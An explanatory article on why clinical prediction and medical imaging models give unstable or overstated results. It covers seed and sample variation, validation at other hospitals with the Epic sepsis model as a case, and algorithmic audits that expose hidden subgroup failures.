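Average scores sometimes vary enough to mislead developers comparing methods. In *Random effects during training* (2024), researchers trained nnU-Net, an algorithm that outlines organs and tumours on scans, with 50 random seeds on each of three tasks. They scored each model by how much its outlines overlapped the reference outlines. On a single held-out test, the best model significantly outperformed 0% to 76% of the others, depending on the task. With five-fold cross-validation, which rotates the test cases through the whole dataset, the range was 10% to 38%. All the models came from the same algorithm, so a significant difference between two trained models is weak evidence that one method is better.

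Newer chest X-ray models can have the same problem. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four models with one seed, then repeated the process with three more seeds. Two models hardly changed. For a third, CheXWorld, the AUROC averaged over several conditions fell from 0.616 in the original run to an average of 0.579 in the repeats.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimate how much this should raise the standard of proof. An earlier analysis had found that 86% of medical image classification papers claiming a better method had more than a 5% chance of being wrong about which method was better. It had considered the uncertainty from a limited number of test cases but not from the seed. For outlining tasks, Sanchez and colleagues add the variation between seeds for each method:

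total uncertainty² = test-set uncertainty² + seed variation of A² + seed variation of B²

If each method varies by one percentage point between seeds, the last two terms alone give an uncertainty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test cases, method A would have to beat method B by about 1.645 × 1.4 = 2.3 points to keep the chance of a false claim below 5%. In the simulations, which used test sets of realistic size, the lead had to exceed three points. The one-point figure came from studies with a few hundred images. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation with larger datasets, so the simulations may exaggerate the risk for those datasets.

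### A different sample of patients

Risk scores built from patient records usually have fewer parameters than image networks, and the main source of variation is often the sample of patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, describe every released model as one of a "multiverse" of models that other samples of the same size would have produced. A developer can't collect hundreds of new samples, but bootstrapping imitates them:

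1. Draw patients at random from the original data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole development process on the new sample.
3. Use the resulting model to predict the risk of every original patient.
4. Repeat these steps at least 200 times and compare each patient's predictions.

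An instability plot shows each patient's bootstrap predictions against the original prediction. The more they spread out, the less the original prediction can be trusted.

Riley and colleagues applied this to GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart attack patients, using logistic regression with eight predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. They fitted the model once with all the patients and once with a random sample of 500.

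| | All 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range of bootstrap predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average difference between bootstrap and original predictions | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |

The small model had the higher AUROC, which stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the bootstrap repetitions. Its predictions differed by 2.3 points on average, but most patients had a low risk, and the differences were far larger for some of the others. If doctors had treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, some patients originally predicted to have a 20% risk would have had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold under another model.

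Miller and Blume used the same heart-attack data to separate the effect of the seed from that of the sample. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds. For networks with more weights than training patients, changing only the seed could change a patient's predicted risk about as much as replacing all the training patients. The networks were much less stable than logistic regression, although their overall performance was often similar.

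They also measured the flip rate, which is how often two runs would lead to different decisions for the same patient. If 20 of 100 models put a patient above the treatment threshold and the other 80 do not, 20 × 80 = 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 32%. A patient whose predictions vary widely but always stay above the threshold has a flip rate of zero.

### A different algorithm or tuning criterion

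In *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) used the data behind ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to test the effect of the choice of algorithm. They trained six kinds of model on the same 5,909 patients and tested them on 3,199 others. When the inputs included the blood marker CA125, the models' AUROCs for telling benign from malignant tumours ranged from 0.89 to 0.92. But for 29% of the patients, the models' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a benign tumour differed by at least 20 percentage points.

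Whether this changes a patient's treatment depends on which two models the developer was choosing between. A neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, put only 3% of patients on opposite sides of the 10% risk threshold for referral to a cancer centre. Without CA125, the neural network and a support vector machine disagreed on 30% of patients. The support vector machine had the worst calibration of the six models, so part of that disagreement comes from a poorer model that a developer could have ruled out by checking calibration.

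*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) found a similar pattern among 4,377 COVID-19 patients in five Brazilian hospitals. Five algorithms predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of 0.85 or 0.86. All five classified 66.5% of the test patients correctly and 11.5% wrongly, so for the remaining 22% the choice of algorithm determined whether the prediction was right. Pairs of models shared between 56% and 80% of the variation in their predicted risks. The predictions differed partly in scale, because one algorithm tended to give middling risks and another gave many close to 0 or 1.

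The criterion used to tune hyperparameters is a less visible choice. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) used Dutch general practice records to tune four algorithms with 15 criteria on each of three prediction tasks. For one patient, models that used the same algorithm and differed only in tuning criterion gave risks of colorectal cancer from 1.5% to 51%. Tuning for AUROC often did not produce the model with the highest AUROC.

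Most of the models agreed with the AUROC-tuned model on more than 70% of yes-or-no classifications. In the lung cancer task, 70% agreement would still mean different classifications for about 13,000 of the 43,342 test patients. However, not all of the 180 models performed nearly equally well. For example, tuning for recall (sensitivity) alone often worsened AUROC, calibration or precision, and Vereijken and colleagues advise against using such one-sided criteria by themselves.

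### How many patients a developer needs

The usual sample-size calculations include a minimum for estimating the overall risk in the population. If the true risk is about 20% and the developer wants a 95% confidence interval of 5 percentage points either way, the number of patients is

n = (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² × 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 246

All 246 patients help to estimate this single number. An individual's estimated risk depends much more on the few patients who resemble that individual, so 246 is far too few to make it stable. In the heart-attack data, where the death rate was 7%, the same formula gives a minimum of only about 100 patients. The model built on 500 patients had five times that minimum, yet its bootstrap risks for a patient at 20% risk still ranged from about 0% to 80%.

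Riley and colleagues also recommend other minimums. Under their criteria, the heart-attack model needed about seven deaths per parameter. The sample of 500 had about four, and the full dataset had 356.

Even if models meet such a minimum on average, the risk that an individual model falls short may be too high. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examines the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. In one scenario, 300 patients gave an expected slope of 0.9, a common target, but the slopes of individual models varied widely around it. The paper proposes instead choosing a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of acceptable performance. This requires many more patients when a model has fewer than about ten predictors, and about the same number when it has 10 to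 30.

### Making predictions steadier

A larger sample is the most direct way to reduce sampling variation, but collecting it takes time and money, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients. A larger sample also doesn't settle which algorithm to use. The ovarian tumour models gave substantially different predictions even after training on data from nearly 6,000 patients.

Averaging several models greatly reduces the variation between seeds. When Zech, Forde and Littman averaged their X-ray networks in groups of ten, the standard deviation of an image's predictions fell from 54% of their mean to 17%. This is close to the expected reduction, since averaging ten independent values divides their standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. However, a hospital using this method has to run ten networks on every image, and the combined system is harder to inspect than one readable model.

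Averaging also doesn't reliably remove a shared fault. If most of the networks use the same shortcut, their average does too. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average may do worse on stress tests than one carefully chosen model, and they suggest averaging only models that already meet the requirements for their intended use.

Developers can also constrain training so that fewer models qualify, for example by removing an input, as in the kidney experiment, or by choosing a simpler type of model. Miller and Blume recommend making stability a main criterion when models are comparably accurate. D'Amour and colleagues argue that, where underspecification is the main problem, a constraint need not reduce accuracy on the standard test. But someone has to know which behaviour to require, and a model that is too simple can be consistently wrong. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing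 Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes using bootstrap samples during training to make individual predictions more stable while keeping the model interpretable.

Instability plots show a developer which patients' predictions depend heavily on the development sample, but they don't make those predictions more stable. Two hundred refits take little compute for a logistic regression but a great deal for a large image network. The plots also cover only patients like those in the development data, so they can't show how models with nearly equal accuracy would differ on images from a new camera.

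### Does it matter if patients benefit overall?

Some instability may be acceptable if a model improves decisions for the population as a whole. Riley and colleagues give the example of prescribing statins to everyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. This may reduce the disease nationally even if another model would have selected somewhat different people. It also matters little whether a patient's estimated risk is 30% or 90% when treatment starts at 10%.

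The ovarian tumour study supports this argument. Ledger and colleagues calculated each algorithm's net benefit at a 10% threshold by counting one for each correct referral, subtracting one-ninth for each unnecessary referral, and dividing the total by the number of patients. All six scored 0.33 or 0.34, compared with 0.31 for referring everyone, so a health system would gain about the same from any of them.

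Doctors are inconsistent too. Zech, Forde and Littman cite a study in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues on about 30% of abdominal and pelvic CT scans, and with their own earlier readings on about 25%. A network that varies between training runs may still be more consistent than the radiologists it assists. But a locked model repeats its arbitrary choices wherever it is used, and Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho warn that this could systematically disadvantage particular people or groups at large scale.

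The population argument is much weaker when a doctor uses a predicted risk to advise one patient. Someone told that their risk is 20% may refuse an operation they would have accepted at 60%, and an average benefit to other patients doesn't make the 20% more reliable. Riley and colleagues therefore want developers to aim for stable individual predictions even when the overall benefit is clear, since most consultations are about what is best for the individual patient.

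The argument also depends on the overall benefit carrying over to the place where the model is used. The two retinal networks performed equally well on every familiar camera, but their risk estimates were calibrated differently on the new one. At a clinic with that camera, the same treatment threshold could help patients under one network and harm them under the other. A developer who accepts unstable individual predictions because the population benefits overall still has to measure that benefit at the clinic, using the exact model the clinic will receive.

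## Testing before release, and what a test score predicts

A developer usually has to predict how a model will perform at a clinic before anyone there has used it, and normally starts with the model's score on a held-out test. The score is a sound forecast if the clinic's future patients come from the same distribution as the test patients. In practice, this means the same mix of ages and illnesses, the same equipment and treatment, and the same rules for deciding who has the disease.

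If the assumption holds, only chance separates the test score from later performance, and the developer can calculate how much chance matters. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 test patients who have the disease. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100) = 0.84 to 0.96

With 10,000 such patients, the interval would shrink to 0.894 to 0.906. But the formula doesn't account for differences between hospitals, so a larger held-out test makes the forecast more precise only for patients like those already tested.

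Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, explain that the assumption usually fails because patients differ from place to place, clinicians measure and define things differently, and both change over time.

### From a held-out test to a trial

A held-out test takes very little extra work because the developer already has the data. It shows whether the model has learned patterns that extend beyond its training cases, provided the training and test sets are separate. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* (2026) warns that if one patient contributes several samples, a random split can put nearly identical samples in both sets and inflate the score. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data by patient. Developers can also inflate the score by choosing the model that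 does best on the test cases and then reporting its score on those same cases.

A model can score well even on a clean held-out test by relying on shortcuts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. When fracture patients were compared with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. Also matching the scanner and the urgency of the order reduced it to 0.52, close to guessing.

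The next test uses later patients from the same hospital to check whether the model still works after recent changes in treatment and record-keeping. The developer has to hold back the newest records or wait for more. External validation then tests the model at other hospitals, where patients, equipment and practices differ. It requires data-sharing agreements and a common definition of the outcome, and many developers never do it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three.

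In silent running, the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores the predictions without showing them to staff. This reveals problems that a tidy research dataset can hide, such as blood results that arrive too late, and lets the hospital count the alerts it would receive. Doctors don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't change treatment or the outcomes used to judge the model. But silent running takes months, during which patients get no benefit from the model, and it can't show how staff would respond to the alerts.

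Only a prospective trial can show whether patients do better when the model is used. Ideally, the trial randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model. This is the slowest and most expensive kind of test, and the developer may have changed the model before the results arrive.

### The same model where the disease is rarer

Two hospitals can get very different results from the same model even if it detects disease equally well at both. Suppose the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and each hospital runs it on 1,000 patients.

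| | 20% of patients have the condition | 2% of patients have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |

A smaller share of patients at the second hospital are sick, so the same model raises fewer correct alerts and more false ones, and most of its alerts are now wrong.

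Calibration fails for the same reason. Suppose the developer calibrated the model at the first hospital, so that it reports a risk of 69% for every patient above the alert threshold and 2.7% for every patient below it. At the second hospital, the actual risks are 16% and 0.2%. The AUROC is 0.90 at both hospitals, so it doesn't reveal the error, and a doctor at the second hospital who trusts the 69% may order a risky treatment for someone who probably doesn't need it.

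If the developer knows how common the condition is at the new hospital, the correction is simple. The odds of disease for a patient above the threshold were 180 to 80, or 2.25. Multiplying them by the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds gives

2.25 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.18

which is a risk of 16%. The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and with real patients they often don't. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a sepsis model at three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34. The simple calculation would predict more reliable alerts for the older group, but their positive predictive value was 13.7%, against 22.9%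 for the younger patients. Specificity was only 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger one.

A model's calibration can get much worse while its AUROC barely changes. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

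### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model to warn hospitals about sepsis. The model, a form of logistic regression, recalculated each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

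*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The cases it found included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

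The workload depends on how doctors use the alerts. If they assessed each patient only at the first alert, they would need to see about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

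Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

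The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. This resembles the chest-tube shortcut in X-rays. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

Epic disputed the 2021 results. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

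With a higher threshold, the model would produce fewer alerts, but it couldn't detect more than the third of sepsis cases it detected at a threshold of 6. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated use of the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This association is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other changes in care could have contributed to the reduction.

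### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced the billing-code label with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version in routine use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

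| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among tested patients | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time, the outside AUROCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. The new version also scored higher at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

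The last row of the table concerns sepsis cases that the researchers excluded. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted, the sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42%.

Doctors could also see the alerts in this study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so they could make a doubtful alert count as correct. The researchers found no change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

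In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the new version on local patients, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They scored the same predictions against three accepted definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the one public health agencies use for surveillance. A developer could therefore change the AUROC by up to 0.09 by choosing a different definition, with the same model and patients.

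The test score also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle and colleagues ran the new version silently, without local training, during 31,951 hospital stays. They first judged it in the usual way, using one prediction per stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest prediction in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one.

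The researchers then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first method did not count false alarms that sepsis patients set off before the final eight hours.

Hospitals often silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the workload, but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

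This preprint covers one regional hospital group, and local training would probably have improved the results. The four-site study also analysed individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, so the drop to 0.62 may be unusually large. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

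### How far scores usually fall

The performance of Epic's first sepsis model fell further than that of most models. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 outside tests of the company's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table shows the five tools with more than one such test.

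| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC in outside tests | Lowest and highest outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

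The combined results were between 0.01 and about 0.15 lower than Epic's own. For every tool, at least 93% of the variation between outside results reflected real differences rather than chance. Some of the lowest scores come from unusual groups of patients. For example, the 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital.

Reviews of other models report drops of similar size. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep learning models in which most models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a fall of more than 0.10. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the development data to 0.64 on external data.

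Part of a drop like that can come from the patients tested rather than the model. The outside data for the cardiovascular models came from clinical trials, which tend to enroll similar patients, who are harder to rank. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so the choice of patients accounted for about a third of the drop.

A developer can't correct for all this by subtracting a fixed amount from the held-out score. The first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

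### Broad testing or local testing

Few researchers would now accept one good external test as proof that a model will work at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues want developers to test promising models at many sites and report how much the results vary. Their example is a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its combined AUROC was 0.77, but at a new site one could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. Deaths there could range from a quarter to almost twice the number predicted.

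Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that external validation should no longer be the standard. They say that researchers choose external datasets based on availability, and that these datasets seldom represent the places where the model will be used. They also argue that many models shouldn't be expected to work everywhere, because their inputs reflect how a particular hospital is run. They would want an explanation if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

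Each hospital would instead test the model on its own past records, run it without showing clinicians the output, fine-tune it on the data collected, and repeat the test at intervals after release. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether test results from other hospitals are useful.

The newer sepsis results give hospitals a strong reason to test locally. The threshold that found 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, and a hospital could not have worked out its own from another's results. All four sites had tuned the model locally, but their AUROCs still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

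But results from elsewhere were also useful. The 2021 Michigan study tested Epic's sepsis model locally, and its results served as a warning to other hospitals that had never checked the model themselves. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without checking them. Even a hospital that did check might have found nothing wrong if it copied Epic's billing-code definition of sepsis.

More recent papers mostly ask for both kinds of test. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, but agrees that no tool is ever fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes matching the tests to the planned use. A hospital that builds a model only for itself could rely on testing it on later patients and running it silently before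 clinical use, whereas a model meant for use elsewhere also needs tests at other institutions. This approach is more practical than a single rule for every model, and it makes companies that sell to many hospitals responsible for broad testing.

Small hospitals may also want outside evidence because they see too few cases to validate a model quickly themselves. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, so one such hospital might need most of a year to reach 100. For a rarer disease, it might never collect enough and would have to rely on results from hospitals with similar patients.

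## Auditing for failures that averages hide

A model that scores well overall at the hospital that will use it can still fail badly on one type of patient there. Suppose the hospital tests a cancer detector on 1,000 patients with cancer, of whom 950 have a common type and 50 have a rare one.

| | Patients | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 950 | 925 | 97.4% |
| Rare type | 50 | 25 | 50% |
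| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If the detector had missed all 50 rare cancers, its overall sensitivity would still have been 92.5%. An audit is a structured search for failures like this one, their causes and their consequences for patients.

### Hidden subgroups

An assessor can calculate sensitivity for the rare type only if somebody has recorded which patients have it, and often nobody has. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification. One label, such as "lung cancer", covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks, and a model may do poorly on one of them without anyone noticing.

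Their most worrying example is a shortcut that Zech and colleagues had warned about, in which a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a public copy of CheXNet, the chest X-ray network, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest tube. The radiologist then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a tube was present. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients already treated with a tube, who made up 80% of the cases. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

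Reviewing errors in this way can reveal subgroups nobody expected, but the reviewer has to spot the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one. An auditor can instead list the important subtypes in advance and label the test cases by subtype. The 2019 study did this for a hip-fracture detector, using 643 fractures. Overall sensitivity was 98.1%, but it was 91.1% for fractures across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% for subtle fractures, in which the bone has barely moved. The neck fractures made up 13% of the total but roughly seven of the twelve misses. This approach takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal failures in subtypes that aren't on the list.

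Software can also search for subgroups by clustering test cases that the network represents similarly. A person then examines the clusters with the most errors. For collapsed lungs, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a tube, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method found nothing useful in a collection of bone X-rays, although the network did much worse on worn joints (AUROC 0.76) than overall (0.91).

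*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore differences unrelated to the label, such as how a technician took the image. The network's internal features may therefore show little trace of an imaging problem that is causing errors. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always follow the attributes developers have on record. It adds that training methods designed to protect the worst-served group usually need data on who belongs to it. The paper proposes CAPRA, a method for exposing subgroups when those records are incomplete.

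### How a medical algorithmic audit works

An audit has to consider harm as well as error rates, because not every weak subgroup is dangerous. The researchers thought, for example, that missing worn joints would rarely harm anyone. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for such an audit, adapted from a general method for companies auditing their own AI. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applies the procedure to the hip-fracture detector.

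The auditors begin by defining the scope, which covers what the system is for, what it should improve, and which outcomes must never happen. The hip-fracture detector was meant to find fractures in emergency patients so that they could have surgery sooner and avoid unnecessary scans.

Next, the auditors map the system and the care around it. They trace each image from the scanner to the model and on to the doctor's decision, noting any step that alters or discards images and any existing check that might catch a mistake.

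Auditors then list the ways the system could fail and rank them. Each failure gets a score for severity, for frequency and for how easily staff would detect it, and these combine into a risk priority number. The hip-fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, where 4 meant possible injury or death for severity and several times a day for frequency. It left out detection because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. The scores are subjective and the ranking only helps auditors decide what to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any total as safe.

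After collecting the system's documents, data and earlier test results, the auditors test it in three ways:

- **Exploratory error analysis.** A clinician looks through the false alarms and missed cases for common features and for mistakes that no human expert would make.
- **Subgroup tests.** The auditors compare performance by age, sex and other recorded facts, by clinically important subtypes, and by any new group that the error analysis suggests.
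- **Stress tests.** The auditors gather difficult cases or deliberately change the inputs. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on chest X-rays, they were running a stress test.

How developers and hospitals respond to an audit depends on what they can change. A developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital usually can't alter the model, but it can require a doctor to check certain results, use a different care pathway for some patients or stop using the system. It can also set a minimum performance level in advance and withdraw the system immediately if performance falls below it. Liu and colleagues caution that excluding a group from the system may leave that group with worse care. The auditors then write a report and plan the next audit.

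### What the hip-fracture audit found

The detector performed very well by the usual measures. On 200 X-rays with fractures and 200 without, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Counting the radiologists' uncertain fracture calls as positive raised their AUROC to 0.985. At its chosen threshold of 0.62, the detector missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm.

The AUROC was still 0.980 on 81 images from Stanford, in California. But at the same threshold the detector missed 10 of 40 fractures, so its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this would make it clinically unusable there. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. They chose that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so a hospital would have to choose its own and check it on patients whose images weren't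 used to choose it.

The planned subgroup tests found little. The detector did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The radiologists had a higher AUROC than the detector in only one listed subgroup, subtle fractures (0.982 against 0.964), and there were just nine subtle fractures.

During the error analysis, a radiologist noticed that hips with abnormal bones, caused by Paget's disease or a badly deformed joint, came up often among the detector's mistakes. The team searched all 400 images for such hips and found six. The detector had been wrong about three of them, compared with an error rate of 2.5% across all 400 images. The team proposed monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips, and possibly excluding these patients from the intended use if further cases confirmed the problem.

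The detector also missed one fracture in which the bone had clearly moved out of place, an error a doctor would be unlikely to make. The subgroup results did not reveal this error. The AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, but a fracture can score higher than almost every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold. The team suspected that the displaced pieces happened to form a smooth curve like that of an intact hip, but they could not confirm this from a single error.

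### How many cases an audit needs

Three errors in six cases can raise a suspicion. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the auditors defined the group after seeing the mistakes. Liu and colleagues want auditors to treat subgroup results as leads and confirm them in a larger sample.

A system can still fail even if an audit finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result.

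| Cases tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

These numbers apply to each subgroup separately, so the total can become very large. Subtle fractures were about 6% of the hip fractures in the 2019 study, and about 14% of the emergency hip X-rays in Adelaide, where the detector was developed, showed a fracture. To find 300 subtle fractures in a random sample, an auditor would need

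300 ÷ (0.06 × 0.14) ≈ 36,000 X-rays

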